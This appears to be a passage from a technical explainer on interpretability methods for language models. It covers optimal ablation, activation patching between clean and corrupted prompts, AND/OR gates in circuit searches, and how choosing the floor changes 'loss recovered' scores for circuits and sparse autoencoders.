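Li and Janson then looked for circuits among the 32,491 connections in their map of GPT-2 small. Their search method, *uniform gradient sampling*, estimates the probability that each connection belongs in the circuit and adjusts these estimates by gradient descent, with a penalty for circuit size. It can fit the replacement constants at the same time. With counterfactual ablation, it found an IOI circuit of 385 connections with a loss of 0.220. The smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, an earlier method that tests connections one by one, had about twice as many connections.

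At 1,000 connections, about 3% of the total, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Counterfactual ablation removes no more information than a constant does, yet it produced a higher loss. In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, Li and Janson call this evidence that spoofing causes most of the loss. The 32% figure alone supports attributing only about a third of the loss to spoofing, and it compares two different circuits.

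Li and Janson also scored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under the other ablation methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the manual one on IOI and 70–84% less on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% and 42% less. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model and probably contain the important parts, so a method that rates them close to the best is more believable. Fitted constants might also narrow the difference by making up for parts that the manual circuits left out.

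### Objections to the lowest-loss constant

A fitted constant can be an unnatural activation, in which case Redwood Research's objection to means also applies to it. Counterfactual activations avoid this objection because they are values the component would really produce, an advantage that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

Li and Janson reply that almost any replacement is unnatural. Component values are so closely related that changing one, even to a value it often takes, nearly always creates a combination the model has never produced. They think a replacement should be judged by its effect on later layers. An unnatural value does no harm if it affects those layers as the original would, while a natural one can still make the model respond as if it had received a different input.

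A single constant may suit some prompts much better than others. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured this for mean ablation of two heads that copy the name in the IOI task. It used a scale on which a head's activations for a pair of prompts sit at +1 and −1, with 0 halfway between. Both heads' means were close to 0 for the median pair, but the mean fell outside the range of realistic activations on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. An optimal constant is also one value for every prompt, so it could have the same problem, although nobody seems to have measured it.

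#### Good default answers

A constant can carry information about the task, even though it can't carry any about the current input. Suppose a component supplies the correct answer, which is +1 on 90% of prompts and −1 on the rest, and later layers pass it on unchanged. The optimal constant is 0.8, and the mean squared error is 0.36. If the two answers are equally common, the optimal constant is 0 and the error is 1. The component does the same job in both cases, but by this measure it is only about a third as important in the first.

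The mean would give the same two figures because this model is linear. In a nonlinear model, however, fitting searches for a default that works well. Li and Janson count this as a strength. It suits their question of how much worse the model must do without the component's information, but it is less suited to claims about how the model normally finds the answer.

In Redwood's dropout example, module M3 takes over when M2's output is zero. Optimal ablation would replace M2's output with zero or a better value, so M2 would appear to hardly matter, which Redwood considers the wrong answer. Li and Janson take nearly the opposite view of dropout. They say that zero ablation accurately measures deletion in a model trained with dropout, because the model has learned to treat zero as "no information". However, they caution that such training makes models more redundant and so harder to interpret.

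"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" also concedes that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for a task. It argues that a model is unlikely to have many of these, since redundancy wastes capacity. That seems too optimistic for the paper's own test case, the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues found backup heads there.

#### Fitting thousands of numbers at once

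Each attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers and each MLP block outputs 768, so a circuit test can fit up to 18,432 numbers. Fitting that many might teach the model the task instead of showing how the model already does it.

Li and Janson answer that constants only remove computation from the model. In the circuit experiments, they also limited the freedom to choose constants by using one per component, the same at every token position and for every ablated connection from that component. They considered using a separate constant for each connection but thought it might add computational capacity.

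Li and Janson's main evidence comes from random circuits of about the same size as the optimized ones. Under optimal ablation, random IOI circuits had an average loss of 2.723, against 0.176 for the optimized circuit, so the constants can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts. To save time, they fitted the random circuits' constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, after a smaller check suggested that random circuits gain little from more fitting.

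The same results do suggest that fitted constants make every circuit look better, including random ones. Random IOI circuits had a loss of 4.529 under mean ablation, and optimal ablation reduced it by 40%. For the optimized circuits, the loss fell from 0.264 to 0.176, or 33%. A low loss under optimal ablation therefore means little until researchers compare it with the loss of random circuits whose constants were fitted the same way.

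Li and Janson also suggest fitting several constants to test whether a component sorts inputs into classes. For each input, the researcher uses whichever constant gives the lowest loss, and a loss near zero supports the claim. This version is more likely to support a false claim, because choosing the constant by its loss gives the model information about the input. On any task with two answers, if a component can control the output directly, two constants that each force one answer will bring the loss close to zero, whatever the component normally does.

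### Use since 2024

Other researchers have used optimal ablation sparingly. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zeros but repeat their experiments only with averages. Mueller and colleagues tested it as one of three sources of replacement values for an automatic circuit search. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits' average distance from full faithfulness was 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual activations, where 0 is best. But they scored every circuit using counterfactual activations, which they note favours circuits found the same way.

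In the one model with a known IOI circuit, they could check directly whether the search ranked the true connections above the others. Counterfactual activations came last in this test instead of first, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These differences are small and come from a single model.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Fitting the constants and the circuit together, as Li and Janson do, took too much computation for Mueller and colleagues, so they fitted the constants first and kept them fixed during the search. Even then, they report that the running time becomes impractical as models grow. The largest ordinary language model for which they give optimal ablation results is Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters.

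## Patching between clean and corrupted inputs

Zeros, averages and fitted constants are chosen without regard to the prompt. In *activation patching*, the researcher takes the replacement value from a second prompt, written to differ from the first in a particular respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt reflect several facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it is a factual statement about a location. Zeroing an activation removes whichever of these facts it carried. Inserting the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while inserting one from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language.

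### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model. For indirect object identification, the two prompts could be:

clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)

corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

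1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one.

If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in each run, the usual score is

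recovery = (patched LD − corrupted LD) / (clean LD − corrupted LD)

The corrupted run is the baseline, so a patch that restores nothing scores 0% and one that matches the clean run scores 100%. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If restoring one head's clean activation raises the corrupted run's difference to −0.7, the head recovers 2.8 of the 7-point gap, or 40%.

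A patch can also score well by damaging the model's ability to tell the two names apart. The corrupted run strongly favours "John", so a patch that only removed this ability would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and advise checking the two logits separately. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, uses only the right answer's logit in the formula. A patch then gains nothing by lowering the wrong answer's logit, but it can still raise its score by raising every answer's logit equally.

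### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is called *denoising* because it puts clean activations into a corrupted run. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run, so it is an ablation whose replacement values come from a corrupted prompt. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary for it.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising any one of the head, the neuron or the two words breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies the whole mechanism. With denoising, only the neuron restores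 the behaviour on its own.

Patching the neuron alone restores the clean output because the model computed its saved activation from two clean words and a clean head. A late component's clean activation already contains the results of everything before it, so a denoising score of 100% doesn't mean the component performs the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as finding a cross-section of the circuit.

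### Four tests of a whole circuit

A researcher can patch either the circuit or its complement, in either direction, which gives the four tests that Miller and colleagues list. To see how the tests differ, suppose a model outputs A + B, where component B copies component A. On the clean prompt A is 1 and the output is 2, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. A researcher overlooks B and proposes a circuit that consists of A alone.

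| Test | Prompt | Patch | Output if the circuit were right | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy performance | Clean | Corrupted activations into the circuit | 0 | 0 |
| Restore performance | Corrupted | Clean activations into the circuit | 2 | 2 |
| Maintain performance | Clean | Corrupted activations into the complement | 2 | 1 |
| Maintain failure | Corrupted | Clean activations into the complement | 0 | 1 |

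Restoring A in the corrupted run gives the circuit a perfect score, even though B, which is outside the circuit, supplies half of the output. B takes the restored value as input and passes it on, so clean information also reaches the output through B. Corrupting the complement prevents this by holding B at 0 regardless of A's value. Clean information can then reach the output only through A, and the score drops to 50%.

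Side routes like this are normal in a transformer, because all later components read from the same residual stream. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that information from earlier components also bypasses the patched activation through this stream. Yet both approaches are common. Of the seven earlier studies whose methods Miller and colleagues compare, four corrupted the complement and three restored the circuit.

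Corrupting everything outside the circuit stops the leak only if the researcher patches at the level at which the circuit is defined. Many circuits are defined as lists of connections. If the researcher leaves a component's whole output clean, clean information also flows along connections that the circuit leaves out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this effect in five Pythia models, on circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping all outgoing connections of the circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An increase that large was not typical, but it is enough to make a failing circuit look convincing.

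The restore test still shows whether setting A is enough to bring the behaviour back when the rest of the model can change in response, which someone who wants to control a model through A needs to know. But it is weak evidence that a list of parts is complete.

### AND gates and OR gates

The direction of patching also affects which components a search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Each gate has two inputs, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

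| Gate | Clean output | Output after noising one input | Corrupted output | Output after denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising either input of the AND gate changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both inputs. Noising either input of the OR gate leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1, so noising finds neither. Denoising finds both inputs of the OR gate and neither input of the AND gate, because restoring one input brings the OR gate's output back to 1 but leaves the AND gate's output at 0.

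Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type of gate, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. In their toy model the inputs are 1 and 1.5, so the clean output is 2.5. Noising one input lowers the output to 1.5 or 1, and denoising one input raises it from 0 to 1 or 1.5, so noising and denoising each find both inputs.

The trouble with OR gates is one case of a general problem with counterfactual theories of causation, which define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If two causes are each enough to produce an effect, neither meets this definition. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability methods inherit this problem from those theories.

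#### What different search methods find

Most automatic searches for circuits use noising, and Chen and colleagues work out how three kinds of search handle an OR gate:

- ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves them removed if the output barely changes. It removes one input of the OR gate without any effect, and then finds that it can't remove the other. The circuit keeps one input, and the order of the search determines which.
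- Edge Pruning learns how strongly to keep each connection and favours small circuits. It also keeps one input, which depends on the starting values.
- EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients while leaving all the other connections intact. It gives both inputs a negligible score and can miss the gate altogether.

#### The effect on faithfulness and necessity

Either input to an OR gate can set the output to 1 on its own, so a circuit that contains only one of them can be perfectly faithful. The researcher can detect the omission only by ablating the circuit in the full model, where the other input keeps the output at 1 and makes the circuit seem unnecessary.

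An AND gate produces the opposite error. A circuit that includes only one of the gate's inputs has a faithfulness of zero, because the gate needs both. But ablating that one input in the full model stops the gate from working, so the circuit gets a perfect necessity score.

Chen and colleagues derive that, in general, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates and one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible necessity, which they call completeness, contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates and one input of each AND gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard redundant parts without lowering the faithfulness score.

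### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues propose running both directions and adding the results. Their search looks for the circuit C that minimizes

mismatch on the clean prompt, with corrupted activations outside C + mismatch on the corrupted prompt, with clean activations outside C

The first term increases if C lacks an input of an AND gate, and the second increases if C lacks an input of an OR gate. The gates can also be labeled by running separate noising and denoising searches. A connection belongs to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both find it.

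They tested this on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, using IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Ablating the combined circuits hurt the model more than ablating circuits from noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, except under EAP, where circuits from noising alone were much less faithful. Denoising alone gave the least faithful circuits.

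The combined search was also more repeatable than noising alone. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, noising alone produced about 22 more differences than the combined search under ACDC and about 90 more under Edge Pruning. This fits the idea that a noising search picks one input of each OR gate somewhat arbitrarily.

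In the IOI circuit, the OR gates found by ACDC nearly always received inputs from heads with the same known role, and the AND gates from heads with different roles. This is what one would expect if OR gates were duplicates and AND gates were successive steps of an algorithm.

The labels are uncertain because they depend on where each search stops. A denoising circuit that is too small will omit some inputs of ADDER gates, which then look like AND inputs. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving the two circuits equal numbers of connections. They found that their measure of misalignment was acceptable at about that point, but a model may not have equal numbers of AND and OR connections. They also concede that it is difficult to show directly that their circuits are better, because faithfulness hardly changes.

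Later papers apply the method to practical problems. *CLUE* (2025) uses it to locate which parts of a language model to change to make the model forget something. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses it to study whether such locations stay valid during further training.

Backup heads are a harder case. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a main head and its backup as an OR gate, but the analogy isn't exact. An input of an OR gate is active on the clean prompt, whereas a backup head may be nearly inactive until something disables the main head. If so, patching the backup's clean activation into a corrupted run should restore very little. Noising the backup alone also does little, because the main head is still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with recovering redundant paths, but looks for backups differently, by testing what matters after a specified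 component has failed.

### How the corrupted prompt defines the question

Like resampling, patching removes only information that differs between inputs, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment is about. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for IOI, which look like this for the running example, "John and Mary …, John":

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
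|---|---|---|
| John and Mary …, Mary | Which name repeats | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary and John …, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The answer's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary …, Alice | No name repeats | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob …, Charlie | All names change and none repeats | All the parts that handle the names or the repetition |

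For example, a head might encode only that the answer is the second name in the sentence. In the second row of the table, the answer is still the second name, so the head's activation stays the same and patching misses it. In the first row, the answer is the first name, so the activation changes and patching can find the head.

Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of corruption matters in GPT-2 small. They denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted prompts by changing which name repeats, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the last, as in "Alice and Bob …, John", they detected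 all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads.

The AND gate probably explains why the S-inhibition heads disappeared. The name movers must attend to the right position, and "Mary" must be there. Restoring an S-inhibition head can direct the name movers to that position, but in this corrupted prompt the name there is "Bob", so the logit of "Mary" doesn't rise. A researcher who tried only one of these corruptions would have missed a large part of the circuit.

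Corruptions also differ in strength. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 0.48 on clean prompts. This dropped to 0.03 when Zhang and Nanda changed which name repeats, and to 0.0005 when they used three new names, because the right name no longer appeared in the prompt. When the probability is already this low, a head that suppresses the right name can't lower it noticeably, so patching scored by probability misses such heads. Scoring by logit difference can still detect them.

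Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the input for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a circuit. A narrow change, such as replacing one name, helps show what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, the researcher should vary everything the circuit supposedly handles, replace the activations outside it with those from the corrupted input, and check that the behaviour persists.

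### Gaussian noise instead of a second prompt

In a 2022 study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. The researchers then restored clean activations to see which ones let the model recall the fact again. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with *token replacement*, which swaps the key words for similar ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum".

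Corrupting prompts with noise and replacing tokens gave different pictures of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last word of the subject, for 145 pairs of prompts. Under noise, the effect peaked in the earlier-middle layers, and the peak was two to five times as high as under token replacement. The noise experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that those layers look up the fact. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. No fixed correction could therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

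Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, because it produces inputs so unlike anything in training. Their evidence comes from the name mover heads in the IOI task. On clean prompts, these heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After token replacement, they behave normally and attend to the other name, because the corrupted prompt is itself an ordinary IOI prompt. After noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

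The corruption method also changes the recovery score. In the same model, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference after token replacement but only 49% after noise, so the same heads can look like a full explanation or about half of one. By some measures, noise also made a head that helps detect the repeated name look harmful.

For the Greater-Than task, Zhang and Nanda say the two methods found mostly different heads. This slightly overstates the difference for the logit difference metric, where three of the five helpful heads under each method were the same, although three heads also appeared harmful under noise and none did under token replacement. Zhang and Nanda call their explanation tentative, and they tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

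The amount of noise also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly, so there is nothing for the patch to restore. They recommend using matched prompts instead. Zhang and Nanda also recommend matched prompts, but would use noise when no suitable replacement words exist.

### What a corrupted twin still passes on

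A close match between prompts makes an experiment precise, but also means the "corrupted" activations still contain a lot of correct information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that detect a political leader or determine that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

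In a faithfulness test, the complement therefore still does part of the task. If a researcher fills it with activations from the Biden prompt, those activations still lead later layers to produce the name of a country, and the circuit only has to determine which one. For this reason, Li and Janson count this as a partial ablation. A score of 100% means that the circuit accounts for the difference between the two prompts, which may be much less than the whole behaviour.

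The same applies to IOI. When the corrupted prompt changes only which name repeats, the complement still carries the names John and Mary, and the circuit only has to select between them. When the corrupted prompt uses three new names, the circuit also has to carry the original names itself. Keeping the original names in the corrupted prompt therefore makes the circuit's task easier in this respect, but it can also make the task harder, because a corrupted prompt whose answer is "John" pushes the model towards "John", whereas three unrelated names favour neither candidate.

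Shared content can also make a patch look more meaningful than it is. Suppose a model has to name the larger of two numbers. The clean prompt contains 90 and 60, and the corrupted prompt contains 30 and 60. If patching a clean activation into the corrupted run makes the model answer 90, the patch may have carried over the comparison or just the number 90.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) separates the two possibilities by scoring the smaller number in the corrupted prompt, here 30, against 60. Copying 90 across can't raise the score for 30. Only a patch that carries "the number in this position is the larger one" can. In the experiments, clean activations made the model output the smaller number, so the patch changed which number the model treated as larger rather than directly changing the value of its answer.

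### When no good twin exists

Patching normally requires prompts that line up token by token, because the researcher copies an activation from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. Many natural changes break this alignment. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models handle damaged prompts, including those with missing words or distracting additions. Both kinds of damage change the number of tokens, so the paper patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, and excludes pairs whose lengths still differ.

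Zhang and Nanda had a milder version of this problem with arithmetic. Their tokenizer splits large numbers into several tokens, so they used only numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. With exclusions like these, a circuit's score covers only inputs that have a corrupted counterpart.

For some behaviours, a suitable corrupted input is hard to write. It is easy to change who receives a drink, but much harder to write a near copy of an ordinary paragraph that removes only the model's ability to continue it fluently. A researcher can instead use averages over a broad reference distribution or fitted constants, but then gives up control over which information the ablation removes. For an agent in a maze, a researcher can make a corrupted input by moving the exit, but this usually changes the correct route as well.

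## How loss recovered is scaled

After choosing a replacement value and running the ablated model, a researcher has a loss, which is hard to judge on its own. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 3.3 to about 3.7%. To express how much that difference matters, researchers turn it into a percentage with the general score formula, here written for losses:

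loss recovered = (floor loss − explanation's loss) / (floor loss − intact loss)

The explanation's loss is the model's loss when the researcher keeps only what the explanation accounts for. Subtracting the score from 100% makes the role of the floor clearer:

shortfall = (explanation's loss − intact loss) / (floor loss − intact loss)

The numerator of this fraction, the damage, doesn't depend on the floor. A higher floor increases the denominator, so the same damage gives a smaller fraction. A harsh ablation can therefore raise or lower a score. Zero-ablating a circuit's complement usually increases the explanation's loss and lowers the score, but using zero ablation only to set the floor raises the score.

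### Three common floors

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing sets its floor at the intact model's loss on shuffled labels. The researcher keeps the model's answers but scores each one against the correct answer to some other input. The model is as confident as before, but its answers are unrelated to the labels. This is equivalent to resampling the output of the whole model.

Work on sparse autoencoders, described below, mostly sets the baseline at the loss after zero-ablating the activation under study. The alternatives are the loss after mean-ablating it and the loss of the best constant guess, which gives every input the same probabilities, based on how often each answer is correct. These two alternatives can differ because the rest of a mean-ablated model may still use information about the input.

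These floors can differ widely. In the earlier example of a component that outputs 5 + s, the squared error is 26 with zeros, 2 with shuffled labels, and 1 with either the mean or the best constant guess. An explanation with an error of 0.5 would score 98%, 75% or 50%, respectively.

With squared error, a perfect model's shuffled-label floor is always twice its constant-guess floor. With cross-entropy, the ratio has no upper limit, because the loss on a confident wrong answer can be arbitrarily large.

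### A worked case with a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation by combining a few features from a long list. Researchers use it because many of the features seem to match recognisable concepts. They test it by replacing the model's original activation with the rebuilt one, called the reconstruction.

A hypothetical model has an intact loss of 3.0. Splicing in autoencoder A's reconstruction raises the loss to 3.3, and splicing in autoencoder B's raises it to 3.8.

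| Floor | Floor loss | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.0 | 96% | 90% |
| Twice the intact loss | 6.0 | 90% | 73% |
| Mean ablation | 5.0 | 85% | 60% |

The autoencoders are the same in every row, but A's score drops by 11 points and B's by 30. The middle row corresponds to a score in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post that calculates it as 2 − (loss with the reconstruction / intact loss). The post describes this score as not normalised by ablation and warns readers not to compare it with the usual one. The score still has an implicit floor, because it is 0% when the loss with the reconstruction is twice the intact loss.

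The zero-ablation floor in this example is a loss of 11.0, which is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability. An explanation measured from that floor therefore gets credit even for the knowledge that some words are more common than others. A's increase of 0.3 is also sizable, since by one rough estimate it is about the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

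For one model and one layer, changing the ablation baseline rescales the scores but can't change which autoencoder ranks higher. Comparisons between layers are less reliable. Suppose a reconstruction at one layer raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3, where zero ablation raises it to 11.0. A reconstruction at another layer raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1, where zero ablation raises it to 4.0. The first scores 96% and the second 90%, although the second raises the loss by only a third as much. The percentages correctly show that the second loses a larger share of what its layer contributes, but they don't show which reconstruction harms the model less.

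### The parenthesis checker

The effect of the floor was especially large in Redwood Research's test of the small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance. Chan and colleagues report an intact loss of 0.0003 and a shuffled-label loss of 4.30. With their final hypothesis, the loss was 1.22, which gives

(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 72%

Only 26% of the test strings balance. Someone who never looked at a string and always gave a 26% probability that it balanced would have a loss of

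−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

The constant guess therefore has less than half the loss of the model that the hypothesis supposedly explains. One author pointed this out in a comment on the online version. The comment gives the hypothesis's score as 80% in one place and 72% in another, but the published losses support 72%.

The table below recalculates some of the scores with the constant guess as the floor.

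| Hypothesis | Loss | Score, shuffled-label floor | Score, constant-guess floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads pass on the results of two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The same, with one test described more accurately | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Adding how two of the heads get their result | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Adding how the third head gets its result instead | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Adding both | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

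Chan and colleagues tested nine hypotheses, and five had a higher loss than the constant guess. Three had losses between 0.52 and 0.55, with standard errors of 0.04, so they were not clearly better than the constant guess. Only the remaining hypothesis, with a loss of 0.30, was clearly better.

The losses are high because the model is very confident even when it is wrong. With shuffled labels it is wrong 39% of the time, so an average loss of 4.30 means that each wrong answer has a loss of about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 1 in 60,000. A few such errors can outweigh many correct answers in the average. In one test of the third head, almost all of the loss came from balanced strings. The head checks for a failure at any position in the string, and the test sampled up to 40 positions separately, so one misleading sample could make the model confidently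 reject a balanced string.

The final hypothesis looks better when judged by accuracy. Under it, the model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

#### The authors' defence

The authors chose shuffled labels because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. A researcher who knew nothing about the model could only propose that its output is unrelated to its input, and the loss under that hypothesis is the shuffled-label loss. On this scale, 0% means no understanding of the model, whereas with a constant-guess floor it means no information about the strings. The authors also said that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and that they used it to help compare losses.

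The later comment concedes that the post should probably have included the constant guess, but argues that the result is still meaningful because resampling preserves the variation in the model's activations and the model is very confident. It predicts that the final hypothesis would do much better than a constant guess if someone refitted the mapping from the model's output to probabilities. A reply in the same discussion objects that, without very extensive justification, other people have little reason to care about a result worse than a constant guess.

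The accuracy figures give some support to the prediction about refitting. If we kept only the model's yes-or-no answers under the final hypothesis and gave each one an 82% chance of being right, the loss would be 0.47. That is below 0.573 and scores 18% with the constant-guess floor, so the explanation does preserve information about the strings. But this score is far below 72%, and it requires a correction that is not part of the hypothesis.

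The shuffled-label floor is appropriate for claims about why this model gives its particular answers so confidently. With that floor, a score of 72% doesn't show that the hypothesis accounts for nearly three quarters of the model's ability to do the task, although that is the more natural reading.

### Scores outside the range and the order of averaging

Loss recovered, like scores based on the logit difference, is negative when the explanation does worse than the floor and exceeds 100% when it does better than the intact model. In the autoencoder example, a loss of 2.9 would score 105% with the mean-ablation floor and 101% with the zero-ablation floor. A score of 105% is no better than 95% as evidence that the explanation matches the model, because the two losses are equally far from the intact model's loss.

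The researcher also has to decide when to average. Consider two prompts:

| | Intact loss | Explanation's loss | Floor loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Average | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 67% or 37.5% |

Averaging the losses first and then applying the formula gives (6.5 − 3.5) / (6.5 − 2) = 67%. Scoring each prompt and then averaging the scores gives 37.5%. The results differ because averaging the losses first weights each prompt by the gap between its floor and its intact loss. The gap is 8 for prompt 1 and 1 for prompt 2, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much.

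Averaging the scores gives every prompt equal weight, but a few prompts on which the ablation barely changes the loss can dominate the average, because their gaps are close to zero. If the floor loss for prompt 2 were 3.1 instead of 4, that prompt would score −900%. The average score would drop to about −413%, while the score from averaged losses would barely change, at 63%.

Averaging the losses before computing the score gives the share of the total gap that the explanation closes, while averaging the scores of individual prompts gives how well it does per prompt on average. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines loss recovered using average losses over a dataset, and *ProtSAE* (2025) uses the same formula for models trained on proteins. Circuit research varies in which order it uses, and the order also changes the IOI circuit's score.

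### The floor in autoencoder research

Zero ablation is the standard floor for sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it in its test suite, and Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls that suite the de facto standard. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) calculates the score from three runs of the model, one intact, one with the reconstruction and one with the layer's activations set to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same on 1,000 128-token sequences of text.

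Zero ablation seems to be used partly out of habit. A co-author of the gated autoencoder paper said in an online discussion that it wasn't a great baseline, and that they used it mostly for continuity with earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The co-author added that it is easier to explain than a mean, which requires saying which data the mean comes from. The choice matters little for that paper's main purpose, comparing two kinds of autoencoder at the same place in a model, because it can't change their ranking.

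The choice of baseline matters more when readers interpret the percentage of loss recovered without considering how it was scaled. Setting the residual stream to zero at every position leaves later layers with no information about the text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the baseline loss so high that even very poor explanations can get high scores. Their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% with this baseline.

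Scores near the top of the scale also leave little room to show improvement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders for the language model Qwen3-8B on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. In two settings, using a hundred times as much data raised loss recovered only from 0.948 to 0.958 and from 0.953 to 0.966. But the extra data removed about a fifth of the remaining shortfall from 1 in the first setting and more than a quarter in the second. The narrow range may not be due to the floor, since autoencoders may learn most of what they can early on. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their metrics, not just loss recovered, got most of the way to their final values within the first tenth of training.

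A random autoencoder can serve as another point of comparison, as random circuits do in ablation studies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the part that picks features or the part that rebuilds the activation was frozen at random values. These versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A third version, in which the random directions used for rebuilding could change slightly during training, roughly matched fully trained basic autoencoders and sometimes beat them. A low loss with the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

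Karvonen and colleagues also consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. In principle, an autoencoder with infinitely many features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, without explaining anything. In their tests of more than 200 autoencoders, the Matryoshka design recovered somewhat less loss than some others but separated concepts better.

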